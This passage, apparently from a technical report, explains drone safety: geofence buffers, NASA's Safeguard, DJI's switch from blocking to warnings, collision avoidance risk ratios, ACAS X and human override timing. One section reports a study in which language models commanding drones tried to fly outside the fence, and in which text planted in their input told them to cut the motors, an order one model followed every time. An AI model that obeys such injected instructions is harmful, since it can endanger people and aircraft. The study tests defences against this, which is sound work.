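| Speed towards the fence | Position error | Travel during the delay | Braking | Buffer |
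|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 10 m | 12.5 m | 32.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 20 m | 50 m | 80 m |
| 32.5 m/s (MK30's top speed) | 10 m | 32.5 m | 132 m | about 175 m |

A fixed buffer wastes a lot of space. In a field 200 metres square, an 80-metre buffer along each side leaves the drone an area 40 metres square, or 4% of the field. At 10 m/s, the drone needs a narrower buffer, which leaves 46% of the field. Some fences therefore adjust the buffer to the drone's speed.

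Fences also often respond in layers: first a warning, then an avoidance manoeuvre, and finally termination, such as cutting the motors. Each layer needs its own distance, and termination can need more than braking. A drone that loses power at a height of 100 metres takes about 4.5 seconds to fall, and at 20 m/s it travels up to 90 metres forward in that time, ignoring air resistance. With the 10-metre position error, the termination line must be 100 metres inside the fence. The drone needs another 70 metres to react and brake before it reaches that line, so the warning must come 170 metres from the fence, whereas the 80-metre buffer is enough only if the braking always works.

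### Safeguard, a fence separate from the autopilot

On many commercial drones, the geofence is part of the autopilot and uses the same processor, operating system and satellite receiver, so if the autopilot fails, the geofence fails too. To avoid this, NASA's Langley Research Center built Safeguard, a separate unit with its own position sensors, which Young, Dill and colleagues describe in *Safeguard*. The unit follows the Simplex design, with the autopilot as the untrusted part.

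Before the flight, the operator loads one keep-in zone and any number of keep-out zones, each a polygon with a floor and a ceiling. In flight, Safeguard predicts violations with two methods, ray casting and winding numbers (which count how many times the boundary goes around a point). It calculates the greatest distance $\varepsilon$ the drone could travel after termination and places a termination line that far inside the hard boundary. The warning line lies farther in, at $\varepsilon$ times an adjustable factor greater than 1. Both lines move as the drone's speed changes.

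A warning goes to the autopilot, which can try to turn the drone away. The termination signal bypasses the autopilot and goes to a separate mechanism that can open a parachute or cut the motors, so an unresponsive autopilot can't block the signal.

The team tested Safeguard on an eight-rotor drone at Langley. In one series of flights, Safeguard only recorded its signals while the drone repeatedly crossed the edge of a keep-in zone. It raised no false alarms and missed no crossings, though the published results don't include the number of crossings. In another test, the drone flew along a road at 8 m/s and a height of 30 metres, on a route that led into a keep-out zone above a junction. Safeguard's warning made it stop and back away. The drone then tried the same route twice more, more slowly each time, and Safeguard turned it back both times. These repeated attempts resemble the chatter described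 earlier, and they happened because the route planner had no instruction to abandon the route.

The team then simulated a failed autopilot that did not respond to the warning. Safeguard triggered a landing at the termination line, and the drone stayed out of the zone. To protect the aircraft, many of the flights used a landing instead of cutting the motors, so they were a weaker test of whether the unit correctly predicts how far an unpowered drone will fall.

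The evidence for the software is stronger. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, report formal proofs for many of its core functions, including the test of whether a ray crosses an edge. The proofs assume exact numbers, but a computer rounds them, so the team also compared the code with the proven version on 500 polygons with 200 test points each. They allowed the two to disagree only on points very close to an edge, where a buffer would cover the difference.

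### Enforcers that replace a bad or late command

A fence can also work on one command at a time. De Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, use small pieces of verified code that they call enforcers. If $\mu(s)$ is a set of safe commands in the drone's current state $s$, the enforcer turns a proposed command $\alpha$ into

$$\tilde{\alpha} = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } \alpha \in \mu(s) \\ \text{any command in } \mu(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

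The replacement command can be to hover or to turn away from the fence. As with the simulated recoveries described earlier, a command counts as safe only if the drone can still avoid danger afterwards, which here means that it will have another safe command available.

A good command can also arrive too late, so De Niza and colleagues added a second enforcer that acts just before each deadline. If the main software hasn't produced a command by then, this enforcer commands the drone to hover. The late command may still arrive, based on old sensor data, so designers have to decide in advance whether the drone should use it.

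The team tested both enforcers on a small indoor drone. A person with a game controller stood in for the learned model, because engineers can't fully predict the behavior of either. The first enforcer ran its checks in Z3, a general-purpose program for automated reasoning, and the team couldn't guarantee how long a check would take. When some checks took too long, the second enforcer kept the drone inside the fence by making it hover. Six cameras tracked the drone's position, so the experiment didn't test the effect of navigation errors.

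### Fences for drones directed by language models

Language models can now direct drones by issuing commands such as "take off" or "fly to this point". Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, treat the model as an untrusted commander. Their software, DroneServer, runs on the ground between the model and the autopilot. It checks every target against its own geofence, and the model can't change or override that check.

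In 110 simulated trials, the team asked eleven models to fly a drone to a point 50 km away, outside the fence. The models declined in 48 trials. In the other 62 they issued the command, and the server rejected it every time, so no drone left the permitted zone. The team also ran the same mission with an older program that had no fence, and the drone left the zone in 9 of 30 trials.

These results show that the models' own caution was not enough, but a target 50 km away is easy to reject, and one 5 metres outside the fence would be a harder test. Checking only the destination can also miss violations along the route. In the notched fence above, the points (50, 150) and (250, 150) are both inside, but the straight line between them passes over the school.

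The researchers also tested the fence on a real drone in a netted cage. During the flight, a script with no language model sent the drone a command to fly to a target 30 metres outside the fence. The server rejected the command, and the drone held its position and later landed normally. This confirmed that the check works on real hardware at speeds up to 2 m/s and heights below 3 metres.

Another of their safeguards failed because it depended on the model. Before carrying out a dangerous command, such as cutting the motors, the server sent the model a warning and a one-time code, and it proceeded only if the model returned the code. When the team planted text in the models' input telling them to cut the motors, one model returned the code in all ten of its trials, and the server carried out the command. The simulated drone was on the ground at the time. The same text also told the models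 to climb to 5,000 metres, but whenever a model tried, the server refused because the command exceeded its height limit.

DroneServer's fence also has weaknesses. It is two-dimensional, and commands from other programs can reach the autopilot without passing through it. The server intervenes automatically only in missions that it manages. In those missions it checks the drone about every two seconds, so a drone flying at 20 m/s covers about 40 metres between checks. Ramos Silva and Burke also found and fixed a flaw in a height check that could have hidden a breach of the fence.

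### How fences fail

The first weak point is the drone's estimate of its position. Tall buildings can block satellite signals or reflect them, and reflected signals arrive late, which shifts the calculated position. If the position error in the 80-metre example is 25 metres instead of 10, the drone can stop 15 metres outside the fence while its software shows it 10 metres inside. Safeguard's designers therefore allowed for a second positioning system. In their tests they used Locata, a network of small radio transmitters on the ground. It works without GPS, but somebody has to install the transmitters wherever the drone flies.

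The map can also be wrong, letting the drone into forbidden airspace if a fence is drawn too tightly or blocking legal flights if it is drawn too widely. Vagal and colleagues generated 1,309 fences from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain. Their fences fitted the real sites more closely than automatically drawn polygons, but they point out that the map lacks information such as altitude. Dill and colleagues instead propose handling fence data by the standards for airliners' navigation databases, which cover accuracy, completeness and whether the data is current.

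Temporary restrictions are especially hard to keep up with. An authority may close the airspace around a wildfire after a drone has taken off, and a fence loaded before the flight will not include the closure. The "Have Leash" hazard analysis found that updating the fence in flight can be dangerous too, because the drone may already be too close to the new boundary to stop in time.

Wind can make an otherwise correct buffer too small. If a tailwind raises the drone's speed over the ground from 20 to 25 m/s, the buffer required in the example grows from 80 to 113 metres. A drone whose motors have stopped also drifts with the wind as it falls. Young and colleagues considered basing the buffer on the strongest winds in the forecast and forbidding take-off above a certain wind speed.

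People can also tamper with a fence by altering the drone's software, its zone data or the signals it uses for navigation. A fence is therefore better at preventing mistakes than at stopping someone determined to cross it.

Finally, the fence's response can be dangerous. A drone that backs away from a boundary may hit something behind it, and one that cuts its motors may fall on someone. A wrong setting can add to the danger, as it did in an accident in Georgia in May 2021. According to the *Aviation Investigation Final Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the pilot was demonstrating a drone made by the Chinese company DJI beside a prison and didn't know about the keep-out zone there. Before take-off, the pilot set the drone's home point inside the buffer of about 20 metres around that zone.

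When the pilot later ordered the drone to return home, it stopped at the edge of the buffer, 17 metres short of the home point. It hovered about 2 metres above a parked vehicle, which kept it from landing, and the fence kept it from reaching the home point. The pilot took manual control four times by leaving return-to-home mode, but switched the mode back on within seconds each time. The pilot then took hold of the landing gear and tried to pull out the batteries, and a propeller seriously injured one of the pilot's hands.

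The NTSB named the decision to hold the drone as the probable cause, with poor planning as a contributing factor. That is fair, but the design also contributed, because the drone accepted a home point that its own geofence prevented it from reaching. A check before take-off could have caught the conflict.

### DJI's change from blocking to warning

A fence can block the drone or only warn the operator. CEN's *Aerospace series* (2026), a European standard, calls blocking "geofencing" and warning "geo-awareness". The difference became a public issue in January 2025, when DJI, with about 70% of the world market, stopped blocking flights in the United States.

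DJI introduced its geofences voluntarily in 2013. DJI (2025) announced that, from 13 January 2025, its drones in the US would show the former no-fly zones as "enhanced warning zones", where the pilot would get an alert in the app but could fly on. The company had begun making the same change in the UK and several EU countries a year earlier.

DJI defended the decision by arguing that operators are responsible for their flights and that regulators had chosen other tools, such as Remote ID, which requires drones to broadcast an identification signal. The old geofence also delayed legal flights, including those by rescue services. A pilot could get instant FAA approval to fly near an airport but then have to wait while DJI manually reviewed a separate request to unlock the drone. DJI's airport zones also followed an international template that didn't always match the FAA's maps. DJI wrote that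 the earlier change in Europe had produced no evidence of increased risk, but it gave no figures.

Critics answered that many violations are accidents. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, wrote of "substantial evidence" that automatic fences had contributed significantly to aviation safety, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025). He expected the greatest effect among pilots who know little about airspace rules. Engadget also noted that pilots can switch off Remote ID on drones under 250 grams, which makes it a poor substitute for a fence on the lightest models.

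DJI's argument about delays is strong, but it supports faster unlocking and better maps more than removing the block everywhere. A company could keep the block around busy runways and active wildfires and use warnings elsewhere. DJI's point about regulators holds for the United States. NBC 7 San Diego's *Drone company's software will no longer stop flights over wildfires* reports that the FAA confirmed it does not require manufacturers to install geofences.

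### The collision over Los Angeles

Four days before the change, on 9 January 2025, a DJI drone hit a Canadian "Super Scooper" aircraft that was fighting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), the pilot launched the drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at the fire damage. The FAA had forbidden drone flights in the area, but he flew the drone at least 2.5 km towards the fire and lost sight of it. The impact made a hole about 8 by 15 cm in the aircraft's left wing. The two crew members landed safely.

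Officials stopped all firefighting flights for 30 minutes, NBC 7 San Diego reported, and the aircraft was out of service for four days. A judge sentenced the pilot to two weeks in prison, a $9,500 fine and $147,000 in restitution, according to Courthouse News' *LA County man gets two weeks over drone crash* (2025).

The collision happened before the block was removed, so the removal can't have caused it, but it is unclear why the old system didn't stop the drone. Courthouse News reported that the pilot's lawyers argued their client had relied on the drone's geofence and that it had failed. Nobody has publicly settled that claim. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Canadair CL-415 C-GQBE, Thursday 9 January 2025* (2025) records that the NTSB determined no probable cause and left the investigation to the FBI. The geofence might have malfunctioned or lacked data on the temporary restriction,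 but there is no public evidence for either explanation.

NBC 7 San Diego counted 168 drone incursions over the Palisades and Eaton fires in a few days, all before DJI's change, compared with 125 reported over California wildfires from 2018 to 2024. DJI's policy chief, Adam Welsh, told the station that people with bad intent would have disabled the fence anyway. Many incursions happened despite blocking fences, but the figures don't separate DJI drones from others, and nobody counts the flights that a fence stopped, so it is unclear how many more drones would have flown without it.

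Warnings have failed since then too. In July 2025, a pilot ignored a no-fly warning and flew over a baseball stadium in Georgia during the All-Star Game, according to DroneDJ's *Feds charge drone pilot after MLB stadium no-fly violation* (2025). In an Oregon case, a defence lawyer told the court that the client had expected the drone not to operate in a restricted area (Haub, *Sentencing Letter*, 2025). If that is true, some pilots still rely on a block that no longer exists. Two court cases can't show how often pilots ignore warnings or rely on the old block, though.

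These disputes concern people flying by remote control. On an autonomous drone, the warning can go to the autopilot, as in Safeguard, and trigger a turn within a fraction of a second. If it goes only to a flight coordinator who takes 5 seconds to respond, the buffer in the 20 m/s example grows from 80 to 160 metres. A coordinator watching a dozen drones may take longer. For autonomous flights, a warning to a person works better alongside an automatic fence than in place of one. Whether that person should be able to overrule the fence is a question of human override.

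### What European rules require

European rules require drones to warn the pilot about restricted zones, but blocking the drone from entering them is optional. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* requires a geo-awareness function in classes C1 to C3, which cover drones of up to 25 kg. The function must let the operator load and update official zone data, alert the pilot to a possible breach, and warn when the navigation system is too poor for the function to work. The last warning is valuable because poor navigation can't be detected from the zone boundaries alone.

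If a manufacturer adds a geofence that blocks the drone, it must work smoothly with the flight controls and not make the flight less safe. It must also tell the pilot when it is blocking the drone. Such a warning might have helped in the Georgia accident.

The rules also limit height to 120 metres. In class C0, for drones under 250 grams, the limit is measured from the take-off point. In classes C1 to C3, manufacturers can instead install a limiter that measures from the take-off point or the ground below, and may let the pilot choose another value. Class C0 has no geo-awareness requirement. The drone in the Los Angeles collision was a DJI Mini 3 Pro, according to AIN's *Drone Pilot Who Crashed LA Fire Bomber Sentenced* (2025), and Engadget put its weight under 250 grams.

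CEN's 2026 standard sets out how manufacturers can show that they meet the geo-awareness rules, and includes test procedures. It assumes that zone data needs no update during a flight, so a drone can comply and still miss a restriction that begins after take-off. National standards bodies in CEN, including the UK's, had until September 2026 to adopt it. In June 2020, when the UK still applied EU law, *UAS Operations in the Open and Specific Categories* (2020) required anyone flying a class C1 drone under the lightest set of rules to keep geo-awareness active and up to date.

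The quality of these warnings depends on the official maps. Unmanned Airspace reported that since January 2026, DJI's class-labelled drones in Europe have relied only on zone data from national aviation authorities. This removes conflicts between DJI's map and the official one, but any zone missing from the official map will now also be missing from the drone. Amazon's MK30, at about 35 kg, would be too heavy for any of these classes, so an operator would have to justify the drone's geofence as part of the approval for the whole operation.

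## Detecting and avoiding other aircraft

Avoiding other aircraft is harder than staying inside a geofence, which requires only the drone's own position and a map. No map shows the other aircraft, so the drone has to find each one in flight and predict its path, often within seconds.

### From planning to last-moment avoidance

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers that keep aircraft apart. In strategic separation, planners remove conflicts before the flight, for example by giving eastbound aircraft odd-numbered altitudes and westbound aircraft even-numbered ones. Amazon does something similar when it plans its drones' routes. In tactical separation, air traffic controllers or pilots keep aircraft apart during the flight. Zongo and Wei's learned policy, which worked better with cautious observations than with corrected commands, does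 this for drones. Collision avoidance, the last layer, works mostly in the final minute before a possible collision.

Planning can't remove every conflict, because Amazon's schedule doesn't include aircraft such as police helicopters and hobbyists' paramotors. The layers also suit different manoeuvres. Katz and colleagues report that changing speed does little to prevent a collision at the last moment but may help keep aircraft apart if done earlier.

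ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2023), also known as F3442, sets distances for these tasks when small drones fly near crewed aircraft. Two aircraft are no longer "well clear" when they are within 610 metres horizontally and 76 metres vertically. A near mid-air collision occurs when they come within 152 metres horizontally and 30 metres vertically.

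### What each sensor misses

Aircraft that broadcast their position are the easiest to detect. With the most common system, ADS-B, an aircraft calculates its position from satellite signals and transmits it by radio. Many older and recreational aircraft don't carry the equipment, so a drone needs other sensors to find them.

| Sensor | Strength | What it misses or measures badly |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver | Gives position and speed at long range | Aircraft that broadcast nothing; errors in the sender's own position |
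| Radar | Measures distance and closing speed well | Exact direction; weak echoes among those from the ground |
| Camera with a learned detector | Measures direction well | Distance; aircraft in fog, in glare or against a cluttered background |
| Microphones | Pick up engines in any direction, even in the dark | Gliders and drifting balloons; engines quieter than the drone's own rotors |

Some aircraft carry only a transponder, which replies to radio queries with the aircraft's identity and altitude. The delay of the reply gives the distance, but the direction is hard to measure.

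A camera can detect an aircraft that transmits no signal, but only if the aircraft appears large enough in the image. With the example camera used earlier for cables, a light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan, approaching head-on, is about 8 pixels wide at 900 metres, and its body is barely a pixel high. If both aircraft are flying straight and will collide, the intruder also stays at the same point in the image, so the detector can't rely on the intruder's movement across the background.

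Microphones detect aircraft with a delay because sound takes about three seconds to travel a kilometre. In that time, a helicopter flying at 60 m/s moves about 180 metres from the position the sound indicates.

Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026), writing for Amazon's drone division in *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, say that a small drone can reliably detect and track such silent aircraft only within a kilometre. A helicopter at 60 m/s and a drone at 30 m/s, flying head-on towards each other, close a gap of 900 metres in 10 seconds. The drone needs several of those seconds to move a few tens of metres aside.

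### The risk ratio

Engineers measure how well a system uses that time with the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{collision in an encounter, with the system})}{P(\text{collision in an encounter, without it})}$$

A ratio of 1 means the system makes no difference, and 0 means it prevents every collision. "Collision" can mean an actual impact, a near mid-air collision or a loss of well clear, so a ratio is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

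Callari and colleagues calculated the ratio for Amazon's MK30 in 10,000 simulated encounters with crewed aircraft. Their simulation reproduced the detection rates and position errors of the drone's real software. When the software predicted a collision, the drone kept its forward speed and moved up to 30 metres off its route in any perpendicular direction. It began returning to the route 20 seconds after the manoeuvre started.

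The team compared two ways to choose the direction. The more obvious one is to steer away from the point where the intruder is likely to pass, but that point may be wrong because a camera measures distance poorly. For example, if a helicopter crosses from the left at the drone's height and the software predicts that it will pass just to the right, the drone steers left. If the helicopter is farther away than estimated, it arrives later and may pass on the left, where the drone now is.

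The other method relies on such errors lying mostly in the plane that contains both flight directions. In this example that plane is horizontal, so the drone climbs or descends, which increases its distance from the helicopter whether the helicopter arrives early or late.

| Intruder | Collisions without avoidance | Steering away from the predicted point | Steering out of the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
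| Hot-air balloon | 566 | 1 | 1 |
| Helicopter | 234 | 38 | 16 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 118 | 22 | 12 |
| Ultralight | 62 | 20 | 5 |
| All | 980 | 81 | 34 |

Steering out of the plane reduced collisions from 980 to 34, a risk ratio of 0.035. It prevented 955 collisions, failed to prevent 25 and caused 9 that would not otherwise have happened. Steering away from the predicted point caused 48 such collisions. Balloons make the overall result look better than it is, because they account for more than half of the collisions without avoidance and are easy to avoid. Excluding balloons, the risk ratio is 33/414, or 0.08.

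The better method also needs room above and below the drone. When the team halved the vertical room to 15 metres, that method's ratio rose to 0.127, compared with 0.088 for the simpler method. A drone flying between rooftops and a height limit might therefore do better to turn.

### The limits in the small-drone standard

ASTM's 2023 edition set these maximum risk ratios:

| Intruder | Near mid-air collision | Loss of well clear |
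|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts ADS-B | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Has only a transponder, or transmits nothing | 0.30 | 0.50 |

If 1,000 encounters with silent aircraft would lead to 200 near mid-air collisions without the system, at most 60 may remain with it.

Amazon's 0.035 isn't comparable with these limits because, for most aircraft, Callari and colleagues counted a collision only if the intruder came within 7 metres horizontally and 3.5 metres vertically. A drone that moves 30 metres out of the way of an aircraft heading straight for it avoids an impact but still has a near mid-air collision by ASTM's definition.

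These limits may also be out of date, because the current edition is ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025). ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), a plan for the next edition, refers to new probabilistic definitions of a loss of well clear and of a stand-in for a mid-air collision. Ratios based on these definitions may differ from those of 2023. The plan also includes a review of recent research, which could change the limits again.

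A low ratio doesn't guarantee few dangerous events, because their number also depends on how often the drone meets other aircraft. The 2025 edition assumes no more than one encounter every four days on average, or about 91 a year. If a tenth of those would become near mid-air collisions without the avoidance system, a ratio of 0.30 leaves about three a year.

The 2023 ratios also apply only when the equipment is working. A separate rule requires the system to fail less than once per 1,000 flight hours in medium-risk airspace, which includes low-level flight over suburbs. An Amazon site with a dozen drones flying throughout its 16.5-hour operating day would total about 200 flight hours daily, so the rule would allow nearly one failure every five days. Most failures would happen with no other aircraft nearby, but the drone still needs a set response, such as landing.

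The limits can be judged against how well human pilots spot other aircraft. *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), from ASSURE, a university research alliance funded by the FAA, reports tests in which student pilots wore eye-tracking glasses while looking for other aircraft. The pilots spotted another light aircraft in 55 of 60 encounters when overtaking it. They spotted a helicopter in 33 of 79 encounters from various directions, and in only 6 of the 24 that were head-on.

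The researchers then used the results to simulate two light aircraft whose pilots both try to avoid each other. When the pilots made an ordinary turn 12 seconds after sighting the other aircraft, the risk ratio for near mid-air collisions was 0.58. Only four of the 16 combinations of reaction time and turn rate in the main results gave a ratio of 0.30 or lower, and all four combined a reaction time of 3 or 6 seconds with a sharper turn than usual. ASSURE concluded that the 2023 limits were reasonable. They require a drone to do better than most of the simulated pairs of pilots did.

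### How ACAS X chooses a manoeuvre

The best-tested avoidance software comes from crewed aviation. Since the 1990s, airliners have carried TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that it cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both do and their pilots follow its instructions.

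TCAS follows handwritten rules, and a small change to one can affect alerts in ways that are hard to predict. It also raises many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace. Its successor, ACAS X, replaces most of the rules with a table of numbers that engineers compute in advance. For each situation $s$ and each possible piece of advice $a$, the table stores the expected cost:

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

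Here $c$ is the immediate cost and $P$ is the probability that situation $s'$ follows. A collision has a very high cost, and an alert has a small one to discourage needless alerts. The computation starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards in time.

Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 10. In situation A, one step before a possible collision, the chance of impact is 5% if the pilot does nothing and 1% if the pilot climbs. The expected penalty is 50 for staying silent and 10 + 10 = 20 for advising a climb, so advising a climb is better. In situation B, the chances are 0.5% and 0.1%, so the expected penalties are 5 and 11, and staying silent is better. The lower penalties, 20 and 5, then become the penalties for reaching A and B from one step earlier, and the same calculation is repeated backward through the final minute.

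In flight, the software may not know which situation it is in. If the sensors suggest a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B, it averages the costs:

| Advice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 5 | 36.5 |
| Climb | 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 11 | 17.3 |

The table therefore advises a climb. The same arithmetic can produce advice that looks strange, such as waiting when an intruder is at nearly the same height but still some way off, until it is clear whether the intruder will pass above or below. If a collision is so close that no manoeuvre would help, the table advises none.

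ACAS sXu is the version for small drones, and ASTM's 2023 edition names it as the reference design. The drone versions use slower climbs and descents than the airliner version and make up for this with turns. Airliners can coordinate their manoeuvres over a radio link between transponders, so that one climbs and the other descends. ASTM assumes that small drones have no transponder, so they can't coordinate with crewed aircraft this way.

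### Neural networks in place of the table

A table of advice on turns has to be large because the advice depends on the intruder's distance, direction and heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are at similar heights. With only 40 values for each of the first five quantities, there are already more than 100 million combinations.

Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, the version for larger drones. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) describes 45 networks, each with five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Together they contain about 600,000 learned parameters. The five outputs score no alert, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. Because the networks only approximate the table, they can recommend a different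 turn from the table in some situations.

Testing can't cover every input, but formal verification can prove a statement about all inputs in a range. Each neuron in these networks outputs either zero or a weighted sum, so for any fixed pattern of active and inactive neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula that a solver can check. But a network with 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, or about $10^{90}$, so solvers must rule out large groups of them at once.

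*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* reduces the work by checking a smaller network. It tests whether networks obey the rule that they must not report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. For 27 of the 45 networks, the method builds a 20-neuron version of each and calculates the largest possible difference between the outputs of the original and the small network. If the small network obeys the rule by more than that difference, the original must obey it too. This showed that 18 of the networks obey the rule. The other nine results were inconclusive, because a small network can break the rule even if the original doesn't.

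Such a proof covers one decision at a time, and a series of reasonable decisions can still end in a collision. A network might recommend a left turn, then a right turn as the geometry changes, then another left, until the aircraft are too close to avoid a collision, even though each recommendation could obey the rule above. To rule out a collision, a proof must also account for how both aircraft move after each decision. Researchers call this closed-loop verification.

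In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) point out that most earlier work had checked the networks alone. They divided the possible situations into small cells and worked backwards from those in which the aircraft collide to find which earlier cells could lead there. They found that the networks were unsafe even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant and ideal turns, and an intruder that flies straight.

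Their result shows that proofs about single decisions were not enough, though it concerns an early prototype and doesn't show how often a collision would occur. In 2025 Katz and colleagues still described such compression as something recent work had explored, while ACAS X itself uses the table. They also called policies from deep reinforcement learning, which need no table, "often brittle". A drone with enough memory can use the table, since looking up an answer takes little computing power. The table still can't help if the camera's learned detector misses the other aircraft.

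### Who must give way

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would deal with silent aircraft partly by changing who has to avoid whom. Crewed aircraft have always had priority over drones, according to DroneXL, a trade news site. The August 2025 proposal would give drones under Part 108 priority unless one of four exceptions applies. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) lists them:

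- The crewed aircraft broadcasts its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative device.
- The encounter takes place in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busy airports.
- The crewed aircraft is taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport.
- The encounter takes place over the most densely populated areas.

The proposal would require drones to detect silent aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over those densest areas. Elsewhere, the pilot of a silent aircraft would have to give way to a drone that might be unable to detect the aircraft.

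More than half of the roughly 3,100 public comments discussed the right of way. Many commenters argued that rules that change from place to place would confuse pilots, and that it is impractical for crewed aircraft to yield to drones. The flight tests support the second point. ASSURE's student pilots spotted a drone with a wingspan of 5.5 metres in only 22 of 50 overtaking encounters, at an average distance of about 630 metres, and a smaller drone would be harder to see. In the simulations, when only the crewed aircraft's pilot tried to avoid the 5.5-metre drone, the pilot prevented 7% to 24% of near mid-air collisions, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot turned.

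Other commenters objected to the detection requirement, arguing that the technology is too expensive and its safety value is unproven. Many preferred that crewed aircraft broadcast their positions, and some called mandatory broadcasting at low altitude the only workable solution. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B broadcasts below 500 feet (150 metres) but decided against it because of the cost to aircraft owners, though portable devices could be cheaper. A smaller group of commenters said drone operators should bear more of the cost and fit their drones with detection systems.

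In January 2026 the FAA reopened public comment for two weeks with seven questions, mostly about those portable devices. It asked which ones exist, how soon others could reach the market, whether they should meet the same performance rules as ADS-B, and whether an existing technical standard would suit them. It also asked whether they can keep users anonymous, what drawbacks a built-in failure warning would have, and what other technologies could make crewed aircraft detectable. Ryan notes that a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

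The case for broadcasting is strong because a drone can receive an aircraft's position from much farther away than its camera can detect the aircraft. But this supports a requirement to broadcast more than a duty to give way, which does little for a pilot who can't see the drone. Broadcasting also depends on a working device. If a portable unit's battery dies without warning, the pilot will still expect drones to keep clear, but a drone with only a receiver won't detect the aircraft and will continue on its route.

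## Human override: what a person can do, and in how much time

When a drone's sensors miss an aircraft or its geofence has the wrong map, a person may still be able to step in. In August 2023, a research drone with a faulty altitude reading flew towards a waypoint very close to the ground, and the pilot prevented a crash by taking over immediately. *HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the team's note on the incident. Someone standing in the field can judge the drone's height by eye even when the altimeter is wrong, but someone who sees only the drone's own data on a screen cannot make that check.

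### Five commands

Most overrides use one of five commands.

| Command | What it needs | When it makes matters worse |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | A radio link, a good position estimate and an aircraft that can hover | Another aircraft is approaching, or the battery is nearly empty |
| Return | A link, a good position estimate, a correct home point and a clear route | The way back crosses an obstacle or a geofence |
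| Land | A link, a good height reading and clear ground | People, traffic or water are below |
| Manual control | A continuous link, a view of the drone or its video, and a practised pilot | The video arrives late, or the control sticks are in the wrong position |
| Cut motors | A working link to the switch and empty ground below | Someone is underneath |

The first three commands pass control of the drone to another automatic function. If "return" uses the same learned obstacle detector that has just failed, the drone will fly back with the same fault. These commands should therefore trigger a recovery function that doesn't depend on the learned model.

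Return-to-home commands fail when navigation fails. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (AAIB, 2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, mentions a DJI Matrice 600 that had a "GPS Compass" error and reverted to manual flight. The pilot ordered it to return to its home point, but it was out of sight before the pilot realised it wasn't responding. It drifted with the wind, hit the roof of a house and fell into a garden. The investigators recommended that commercial operators routinely practise emergencies and specify how their pilots will stay competent at manual flying.

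Cutting the motors requires no navigation but is irreversible. The AAIB notes that a blunt 5 kg object falling about 3 metres, with an energy of about 140 joules, could kill someone. Amazon's MK30, at about 35 kg, would gain more than 130 times that energy in a fall from its lowest cruising height of 55 metres, ignoring air resistance.

### The seconds before the drone reacts

A person has to notice a problem, understand it, choose a command and send it, and then the drone has to start the manoeuvre. If all this takes four seconds, a drone flying at 20 m/s covers 80 metres before it starts to brake. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes another 50 metres.

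A four-second response is optimistic. The FAA's long-standing guidance allows pilots of crewed aircraft 12.5 seconds to see and avoid another aircraft. The table compares the FAA's breakdown of those 12.5 seconds with an example of a four-second response.

| Step | Four-second example | FAA guidance | Distance at 20 m/s, using the FAA's times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the object and recognise it | 1 s | 1.1 s | 22 m |
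| Understand that a collision is likely | 1 s | 5 s | 100 m |
| Decide what to do | 1 s | 4 s | 80 m |
| Move the controls or send the command | 0.5 s | 0.4 s | 8 m |
| Wait for the aircraft to respond | 0.5 s | 2 s | 40 m |
| Total | 4 s | 12.5 s | 250 m |

Understanding and deciding take 9 of the 12.5 seconds, so a faster radio link would save little time. These figures weren't measured on drone operators. A small drone responds faster than an aeroplane, but its supervisor may be looking at another screen when the problem starts, and the video may already be half a second old.

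Whether an override can help depends mostly on how quickly the danger develops. A drone that detects a power line 10 metres ahead at 20 m/s has half a second, too little for any person to act. A silent helicopter 900 metres away may leave 10 seconds, less than the FAA's total. The hesitation monitor that Khatiri and colleagues tested gave 42 to 50 seconds' warning on average, which is plenty. If a drone is heading for the wrong address 5 km away, the operator has about four minutes.

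The delay does less harm if the drone slows or stops while the person thinks. A drone that hovers and requests instructions when its monitor raises an alarm covers no distance during those 12.5 seconds. Hovering still uses battery power and doesn't suit every danger, but it often makes the decision less urgent.

### When taking over sends the drone away

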